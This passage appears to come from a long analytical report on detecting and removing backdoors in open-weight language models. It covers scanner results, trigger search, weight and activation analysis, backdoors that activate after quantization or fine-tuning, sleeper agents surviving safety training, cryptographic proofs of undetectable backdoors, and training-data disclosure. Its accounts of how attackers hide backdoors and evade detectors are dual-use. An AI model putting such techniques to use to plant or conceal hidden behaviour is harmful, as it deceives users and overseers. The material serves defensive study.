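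The 41 models differ in size, fine-tuning method and random seed but share essentially one backdoor. The fourth step also requires a measure that suits the behaviour. For the fixed reply, the team measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For insecure code, they used an automatic vulnerability checker and flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. An examiner who didn't know what the attacker wanted would need a measure for every behaviour of concern.

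Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and recommends using it alongside other defences. In an outside test reported in *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two.

Memorisation may also be weaker when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner but did not run the full procedure.

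### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 21 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). If the scanner wrongly flags a fraction p of clean models, the chance of no false alarms among 13 is (1 − p)^13, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 21 percent.

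Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 is backdoored. This proportion is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real one. A scanner that detects 36 out of 41 backdoored models would find about 88 of the 100 in this group. The number of clean models it wrongly flags would depend on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
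|---|---|---|
| 21 percent | about 20,600 | 0.4 percent |
| 1 percent | about 1,000 | 8 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 100 | 47 percent |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, slightly more than half of the flagged models would be clean. To show with the same confidence that the rate is that low, the team would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

The true rate may be far below 21 percent. This scanner also supplies a candidate trigger with each flag, and someone can type it in to see what happens, which would make many false alarms easy to dismiss. Other scanners give less information. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that sorts models into backdoored, suspicious and clean. On its first panel of three backdoored and five clean models, it labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action.

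### Searching for the trigger

An examiner can search for an input that sets off a poisoned model's bad behaviour, an approach called trigger inversion. It works on classifiers with a handful of possible outputs. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it has difficulty with language models because the examiner knows neither the trigger nor the output the attacker wants, and a search for both at once tends to oscillate without converging.

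A scanner called BAIT avoids part of this problem by looking for the output the attacker trained the model to produce. It appends each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks what the model writes next. If the output is a fixed sentence, its opening token makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT detected fewer backdoors than its developers claimed. BAIT also cannot look for behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

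The largest test of trigger search is ToxScreen. Hughes and colleagues assume an examiner who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The examiner has no training data or clean version of the model, and does not know whether anyone poisoned it. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the model complied with harmful requests, labelled harmful prompts as safe, answered in a strongly negative tone, or disparaged a particular person. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" to a writing style.

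The team first tried three methods that follow gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. One of them swapped tokens step by step to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. This makes sense, because many strings can produce the behaviour and nothing in the search favours the one the attacker chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that gradient search recovered only about 16 percent of the triggers in an earlier public contest, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

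A much simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each into roughly 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the model then misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The token "pls" overcame one Llama model's refusals 97 percent of the time and outranked every other token.

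But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates and inserted each candidate where the attacker had put the trigger. An examiner without that knowledge could still try every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, this would take 15 million responses, which is a lot of computation but possible. Two-token phrases would take 1.5 trillion. The result therefore shows that an examiner can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates, but finding longer triggers remains hard. Microsoft's scanner addresses this difficulty by drawing its candidates from leaked text.

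Jailbreaks also produced false hits here. In one model meant to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens changed the answer, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced the false hits by using the weights to measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on the weights and the input together. Planted triggers weakened this dependence, while most jailbreaks did not. Discarding candidates that weakened it by less than a fifth removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

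Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find by accident. When the team trained a Llama model on phrases related to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, in some cases 97 percent of the time. The backdoor that disparaged one person had no trigger phrase, and Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest of the set. An examiner cannot find it with a token search unless they already suspect who the target is.

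### Poison without a trigger phrase

Sun and colleagues studied a similar attack, in which the task itself activates the behaviour. One of their models usually mentioned Guatemala when asked for a short verse. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 normal examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

They then ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 of these models and on eight clean ones. It flagged none of them, and the median score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones. The scanner's first step partly worked, since fragments of the planted content leaked from all 18 poisoned models. But its later steps search for a string that changes the model's answers, and these models have no such string.

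The team's own method compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where their next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60 percent of the suspect's answers and none of the base model's. The method identified the target task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the misses were attacks that had not worked well, and it found 45 of the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. But the examiner's list of tasks has to include the target task. When the team removed it from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean.

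White-box access did not improve these results. When the team compared the two models' internal values, the right task was among the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 models, depending on which values they used, compared with 73 using output probabilities alone. The internal values became more useful only when the team also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task. For this kind of poison, an examiner gains more from having the base model than from reading the suspect model's weights.

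### Reading activations

Activations are the intermediate values a model computes for a given input. A model that behaves differently when its trigger appears will usually have different activations too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments where simple classifiers used activations to predict when a backdoored model would misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random bad case above a random normal one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Some of the classifiers were trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

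These classifiers respond only once the trigger is in the input. They could stop a backdoor as it activates, which is valuable to someone running the model. But to use them to check beforehand whether the model has a backdoor, an examiner would need prompts that set it off, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Researchers who already know a backdoor's trigger can study the backdoor in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into separate features, on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from a known harmful action and searched for internal changes that would produce it, hoping that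 these would reveal the circumstances that trigger it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker can also train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the base model's on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues tested whether this would hide the backdoor from detectors that look for such differences. The added training weakened some kinds of backdoor but not others. Backdoors that changed the tone of the answers still worked about 68 percent of the time, excluding models that the training had ruined. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without the added training.

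### Reading the weights themselves

Khilar's method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from them to get ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, ΔW in the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly.

To measure this, Khilar takes x(k), the internal values that token k produces at a given layer of the base model, and calculates s(k), the average length of the vector ΔW·x(k) over the matrices that read those values. This raw score is nearly useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also fine-tunes at least five clean models from the same base and uses them to work out the normal score m(k) for each token and its standard deviation d(k).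 The final score is

z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k).

The method returns the token with the highest z at any layer it examines. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the procedure and then tested it on triggers not used to develop it. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched, because the signal moved to slightly later layers that the procedure also examines.

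The method failed every test against two other attackers. One kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with harmless-looking changes, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. The other knew the formula and penalized high trigger scores during training. Khilar tried this on two triggers at four penalty strengths, and the method failed all eight times. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on normal questions did not change. In all eight models the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

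The method also detects a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model, which had lost its backdoor, the method still identified the trigger.

None of the models in the main tests had more than 0.5 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the method would work on models of the sizes people use. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 100 percent on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65 percent on models with 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the final report on TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, which found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

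### Backdoors that appear after the user changes the model

All these methods examine the model as its publisher released it, but many people run a modified version. Willison's copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, was quantized. An attacker can design a backdoor that is inactive in the released file and becomes active after a change such as quantization.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can train a backdoored model, work out the range each weight can move in without changing its rounded value, and then train the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model is then harmless, but rounding it in the expected way restores the backdoor. The attacker has to predict the rounding method, which is not hard when most people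 use the same few public tools.

An attacker can also prepare a model that misbehaves only after a user fine-tunes it. The attacker repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it briefly on ordinary data as a user might, and checks whether the copy misbehaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that such copies misbehave while the original does not. This attack is less predictable than the rounding attack because users choose their own data and settings.

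Even a perfect test of the published model's behaviour would miss both attacks, because that model doesn't misbehave on any input. Users have to examine the version they will run, and re-examine it after every change. A scan by the publisher or a hosting site is therefore of limited use to people who later compress or adapt the model.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A user who cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it anyway. The best-known evidence that this may not work is a 2024 Anthropic study, which Bullwinkel and colleagues took as their starting point. Anthropic's researchers built "sleeper agents", models with the two kinds of backdoor that Microsoft's team later used to test its scanner. The Anthropic researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts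 that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

This is probably because training corrects what a model does on the examples it sees. If no example contains the trigger, training does little to change the triggered behaviour. The behaviour can still fade, as the language-switching backdoor in Pythia did during further pretraining on clean data, but a user can't count on that. Khilar retrained the early layers of backdoored GPT-2 models on clean data for up to eight passes, and none of the 20 models lost its backdoor, though one model from the Qwen family did.

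Some newer methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal values to produce the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance, so the trainer must know which behaviour to suppress.

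Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the model, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer parts than general knowledge. Removing half of the attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21 to 10 percent, but the model kept only about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that change the tone of answers, pruning weakened the model about as much as it weakened the backdoor. When they removed 90 percent of the model, these backdoors became more active, while the model's general knowledge score fell to chance level.

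A user who tries any of these methods also has no good way to confirm that it worked, because without the trigger, a model with its backdoor intact looks the same as a repaired one.

### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should lower a user's suspicion depends on the kind of backdoor they have in mind. Suppose again that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of being backdoored. If the backdoor would be like the 41 fixed-reply ones in Microsoft's test, the scanner would miss it about 12 percent of the time, so a clean result reduces the chance to roughly one in 8,000. If the backdoor would be tied to a task, a clean result leaves the chance at about one in 1,000, because the scanner flagged none of the 18 such examples it was given.

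An attacker who follows this research can choose the second kind, or train against a published detector as Khilar did. Scanning therefore protects best against people who reuse a standard recipe and don't expect anyone to look. It is still useful for checking altered copies from strangers, where such attackers are most likely to appear. It is much less useful against a skilled developer, and for some specially constructed models, researchers have proved that no efficient examination could find the backdoor.

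The third premise therefore needs rewording. A user can sometimes find a backdoor from the weights, and a trigger that works when typed in is strong evidence of one, but failing to find a backdoor cannot rule one out. This weaker premise still supports the argument, because relying on a model's output requires some assurance that the model has no hidden behaviour.

Information other than the training data sometimes helped examiners most. Sun and colleagues needed the base model, and Khilar needed the base model and several clean models derived from it. Even without the training data, a user who knows for certain which model a download came from can run comparisons that someone with only the file cannot.

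## Proofs that a planted mechanism can be undetectable

Today's scanners miss many backdoors, but a better scanner might catch them. Some cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of model, a backdoor could escape every possible scanner, assuming that some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. If these proofs applied to the language models people download, the third premise would hold whatever tools researchers developed.

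*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of research. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but it is much harder to check whether the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The company could sell that secret to applicants.

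### What "undetectable" means

The honest training procedure takes data and returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. The attacker uses a different procedure, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a similar input x′ that gets the opposite label, so h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many different models. Suppose a tester receives one model and has to say which procedure it came from. If A is the tester's method and A(M) = 1 means that it judges model M to be backdoored, the tester's advantage is

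|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|.

A tester who ignores the model and guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

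Statistical indistinguishability is about testers with unlimited computing time. The best advantage any of them can have is the total variation distance between the two procedures,

d = ½ ∫ |p(M) − q(M)| dM,

where p and q are the probability densities with which the procedures produce model M. The distance is 0 if the procedures produce every model equally often and 1 if no model could come from both. They are statistically indistinguishable if this distance shrinks towards 0 as the models grow.

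A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if testers who can also read the weights cannot detect it either. The third premise is about people who have the weights, so it would need white-box undetectability to support it.

### A digital signature hidden in the input

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, with a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

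The attacker starts with an honest model h and divides its input into three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a string σ that could hold a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To force an answer, the attacker sets y to 0 or 1, signs the pair (w, y), and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model otherwise behaves exactly like the honest one.

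A tester who found an input on which h and h̃ differ would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do that, even with the complete description of h̃, because that description contains only the public key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

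Seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help much either. Each signature works only for its own message, so someone who has seen many altered inputs still can't make a new one that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The backdoors in the previous section lack it, because anyone who learns the trigger phrase can use them.

But this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. The model has to contain a signature checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reads the network may recognise it. With some signature schemes the checker needs only four layers, so it could run alongside a deep model without making it deeper, but nobody has proved that it would look like trained weights. The result is therefore more worrying for customers of hosted models, who can't inspect the weights, than for people who download them and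 have a chance of finding the checker.

### Tampering with only the random numbers

Their second construction has no such checker to find. It applies to a simple type of network, called random Fourier features, that has a single hidden layer between input and output. For an input x made up of d numbers, unit i in that layer computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and gᵢ·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The number bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ and leaves gᵢ and bᵢ fixed. The model's answer is the sign of the sum of all wᵢφᵢ(x).

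The attacker chooses a secret list s and draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign:

φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too, provided the sum was not too close to zero. The list s can be mostly zeros, so the attacker needs to change only a small fraction of the input.

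The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. To prove that no efficient test can detect this, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any such test into an efficient method for solving two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. The proof assumes that at least one of these is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Nobody has proved this, but the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

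This backdoor is white-box undetectable, meaning that a tester cannot detect it even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the attacker claims to have used. The result therefore also counts against the fourth premise, that a trusted source and known training data would rule out unwanted behaviour. For this type of network, a user could know the exact data, confirm that the developer used the right algorithm, and still have a backdoored model. As with Thompson's compiler, the tampering happens in a part of the process that a reader of the source material never sees.

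The construction has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other input too. Second, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later noticed that the key gives its owner no real advantage. Many models have adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, and in this type of network anyone can efficiently find stronger ones than the key provides.

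### The 2026 result for deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report this weakness and describe a backdoor that avoids it. The backdoor applies to networks with many layers and is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal it.

The networks have to meet three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a table A of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training leaves A unchanged. The table has n columns and m rows, with m much smaller than n, so this layer compresses n input numbers into m.
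2. The later layers can't stretch or shrink distances too unevenly. If they multiply the distance between two points by at least a and at most b, then β = b/a is their distortion. Training can otherwise change these layers freely.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input x barely changes the output of the first layer, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers then receive almost the same numbers and give almost the same output, even though the inputs differ. The earlier constructions instead made a model treat similar inputs differently. Someone could use this backdoor to get a forbidden item past a detection system.

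Finding a z that works this well for a random table A appears to be intractable, and the proof again assumes that lattice problems are hard. The trainer avoids this search by first choosing z at random and then drawing each row of A from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that the row's product with z is tiny.

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't expose the backdoor. A tester could try all 2^n possible lists, but honest tables have suitable lists too. For a random row, the product with z is typically around √n in size. The chance that it is smaller than κ√n, for some small κ, is about 0.8κ, and the chance that this happens in all m rows is (0.8κ)^m. The expected number of suitable lists is therefore 2^n(0.8κ)^m, which stays above 1 until κ falls to roughly 2^(−n/m). A tester who found a suitable z would learn nothing, because almost every honest model has one, and the dishonest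 trainer differs only in knowing it.

The two kinds of table differ slightly in distribution, because a table with more suitable lists is more likely to come up when the trainer starts from z. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable lists varies little from table to table, and that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

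They measure the power of the backdoor by its strength. Its numerator is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient attacker without z can achieve, using any two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance that the trainer gets by adding z to an input. A strength above 1 means that the trainer can do something nobody else can. The theorem guarantees a strength of order

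2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β).

Suppose n = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000. The distance between honest and backdoored models is then about √(10,000/1,000,000) = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If half of all models were backdoored, even the best tester would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The strength is 2^100 divided by 100,000β, or about 1.3 × 10^25/β. With a distortion β of 1,000, the closest outputs anyone else could efficiently produce would still be about 10^22 times further apart than the trainer's.

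An advantage of 0.1 is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test achieves an advantage of this order. The tester squares every number in A and adds up the squares. Each backdoored row barely varies in the direction of z, so the total tends to be lower for a backdoored table. In the example, the total would average 10 billion for honest tables and 10,000 less for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 141,000 from table to table. A tester relying on it would be right about 51.4 percent of the time, and would need around 800 models from the same trainer before the difference in the average reached two standard deviations of that average.

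Bogdanov and colleagues also ran small experiments. With n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, they planted lists for which the length of Az was between 1.6 and 3.3 × 10^−10. The best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03 to 0.13, which is 200 to 400 million times larger. But these backdoors were much stronger than the theorem allows. For n = 100 and m = 10, 2^(n/m) is only 1,024. Tables with backdoors this much stronger are not statistically close to honest ones, and the researchers say only that it is plausible no efficient test would tell them apart.

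They also backdoored a small model that compares pictures of clothing. Its first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the theorem offers little protection against detection at that size. They did not calculate the actual distance.

### Using the same mechanism to prove who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could also plant z and later reveal it to prove that a model is theirs. Anyone could then give the model two inputs, z and a list of zeros, and check that the outputs are almost the same, without access to the weights. No one else could have found such a z efficiently, even by studying the weights, and planting it barely affects the model.

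Once the developer has revealed z, other people can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues propose preventing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the developer knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs usually require a lot of computation, but they expect this one to be manageable because the check consists only of running the model twice.

This would show only who generated the random numbers in the first layer, not who trained the model. It would still point to that person if somebody else had retrained all the later layers, and it would not reveal anything about the training data. The theorem also applies only to the model as released. Someone who copied the model could make a small edit to A so that its product with a list of their own is close to zero, and then claim the edited copy as theirs.

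### How much this says about language models

None of the white-box proofs above covers an ordinary language model. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues allow more layers, but their proof doesn't cover a trained first layer, and developers of language models train every layer. Language models also contain normalisation steps that can map different inputs to the same output, which the limit on distortion forbids. Standard image classifiers have the same problem because they compress their results into a few categories at the end, so Bogdanov and colleagues instead tested a model that compares pictures.

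The guarantee also weakens with depth. A common component between layers shrinks negative numbers to 1 percent of their size, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. In the example above, the guaranteed strength would fall below 1 after about 12 layers. A first layer that compresses more would make up for this, since the strength grows exponentially with n/m. The proof also allows calculations to use as many digits as they need, but developers usually store weights in 16 or 32 bits, and rounding would probably weaken a backdoor that depends on such a precise cancellation.

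According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original, but it is far too slow for practical use. The proof also compares the backdoored model with an "honest" model that itself contains obfuscated code, which no normal developer would put there. Two papers from 2026 target more realistic image classifiers, but neither proves statistical undetectability.

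In all these constructions, the person who holds the key has to alter the input. Users of a coding model, however, also worry that it will insert flaws in response to their own, unaltered prompts. A backdoor that often did this could not be undetectable in the sense defined here, because a tester who tried the same kinds of prompt would see that the model behaves differently from an honestly trained one. An undetectable backdoor would have to respond only to an input that almost never occurs by chance. An attacker could still trigger it in a local model, but would have to find a way to deliver that input, for example in a web page that an agent reads.

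A more general result explains why these proofs can be correct and still leave open whether backdoors in real models can be detected. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attackers whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the function that the model computes. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning for some classes of function, but impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Neural networks in general can carry out any computation that a circuit can, so a scanner that works on every possible network is unlikely. Ordinary training produces only a small and unusual subset of these networks, and nobody knows whether that subset is rich enough to support obfuscation.

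So the theory supports a limited version of the third premise. A user can't assume a universal scanner exists, and for some networks no scanner will ever work. It is still unknown whether a skilled developer could hide a useful backdoor in a normal language model from everyone.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, but further training doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can also fail against their signature backdoor, which contains a checker that outputs "no valid signature" for every ordinary input. Training changes a weight only if a small adjustment to it would affect the output, and small adjustments to the checker generally have no effect on ordinary inputs. Further training can therefore change the rest of the model while leaving the backdoor intact.

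They also prove that an attacker can make an entire network resistant to training. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the output stays the same and training leaves every weight unchanged. In practice, a user would easily notice that fine-tuning had no effect. It is unclear whether the backdoor in the random Fourier features would survive further training of the hidden layer. The 2026 proof requires that training never change the first layer, so retraining that layer might well break its backdoor.

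Another option is to add random noise to the input. The user runs the model on many noisy copies of x and averages the answers, so that a small, precise change to the input no longer has much effect. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged model h* satisfies

|h*(x) − h*(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. This holds for any model, however malicious its developer. To keep an attacker from moving the output by more than 0.5, σ has to be about 7.7 times the size of the attacker's change.

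The user therefore has to know how large that change could be. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and if the user responds by adding more noise, the model will at some point become useless for normal inputs. By Goldwasser and colleagues' formula, averaging also takes about 740 runs to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95 percent confidence, and about 74,000 to get within 0.01. Noise does not protect against the 2026 backdoor, because averaging limits how differently a model can treat similar inputs, and that backdoor makes it treat different inputs alike. It is also hard to see what the equivalent of this noise would be for a language model, where changing words at random can change the request.

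*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explores a different use of randomness, from the theory of programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program is meant to add numbers modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. A user who wants to know 340 + 25 picks a random number, say 618, and uses the program to compute 340 + 618 and 25 − 618. The results are 958 and 407, which the user then has the program add to get 365. The program never computes 340 + 25 directly, so an error planted at that input has no effect. Each of the three computations has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most 45 percent of the time, and the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result.

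This works because addition lets the user replace any question with random ones and still recover the answer. Some models may compute functions that allow the same trick, but there is no obvious way to do it with a request to write a web page.

The most direct remedy for tampering with random numbers is to remove the developer's control over them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this: the user can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that they generated them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. In each case the developer also has to prove that they ran the agreed algorithm correctly. This would stop both the random Fourier features backdoor and the 2026 one, since both involve tampering only with the random numbers.

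But proving that a training run was correct takes considerably more computation than the run itself. The method also assumes that the user has specified the algorithm and the data and is paying only for computing power. When the developer also supplies the expertise, as with every open-weight model, there is no agreed procedure to check the training against. Someone who downloads a finished model is also too late to supply the random numbers used in training. The developer would have had to commit to a random seed before training began. Publishing the random numbers afterwards isn't enough, because tampered numbers look just like honestly generated ones.

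## What knowing the training data means, and whether it is enough

The fourth premise, that a trusted source and known training data would rule out unwanted behaviour, fails for one simple kind of network. Tampering with the random numbers can produce a backdoored model even when the user knows the data exactly. For language models, whether the premise holds depends largely on what "known" means. *Running open LLM models*, by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, describes an ideal in which anyone with the data and a full account of the training could rebuild the model, and would have an audit trail of its contents. Few developers publish enough for anyone to try rebuilding their models.

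### Four grades of knowing

Developers can disclose their training data to four degrees, each more demanding than the last.

| What the developer provides | What a reader can check | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary | Which kinds of data went in, and roughly how much | Which documents went in |
| A list of sources | What those sources contain today | Which parts the developer kept after filtering |
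| The full dataset | Whether a particular text is there, and how often | Whether the developer trained on all of it and nothing else |
| Proof that this dataset produced these weights | That the weights come from this data | How the model will behave on every input |

Disclosure laws mostly require only the first grade. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, even if they release the weights openly. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The Commission's template for the summary has fields for the names of large public datasets, the names of commercially available models that generated synthetic data, and the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of text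 collected. An obscure website where an attacker planted poisoned data would therefore probably not be listed.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a high-level summary of the datasets behind them. Developers must state who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Both laws mainly help people who want to know whether a developer used their work or personal data, and are of little use to someone worried about a backdoor.

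The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI, and that definition reaches the second grade. Since October 2024 it has required developers to list all public training data, all data that others can obtain from third parties, and where to get both. Developers only have to describe data they cannot share, but in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. A sceptic could then build a replacement but wouldn't learn much about the original, because two models can perform equally well on every ordinary task even if only one has a backdoor.

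Fully open model families reach the third grade. mySociety's examples are OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. It places IBM's Granite models between open-weight and fully open, because IBM has licensed the training data but doesn't let the public read it.

The audit trail that mySociety describes needs the fourth grade, which hardly any released model offers. A developer could leave a few files out of the published dataset, and nobody reading the rest would notice. Repeating the training might expose the omission, but a large run costs millions of dollars and doesn't by default produce exactly the same weights, so a small difference could come from a missing file or from rounding.

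### Clean data and a compromised model

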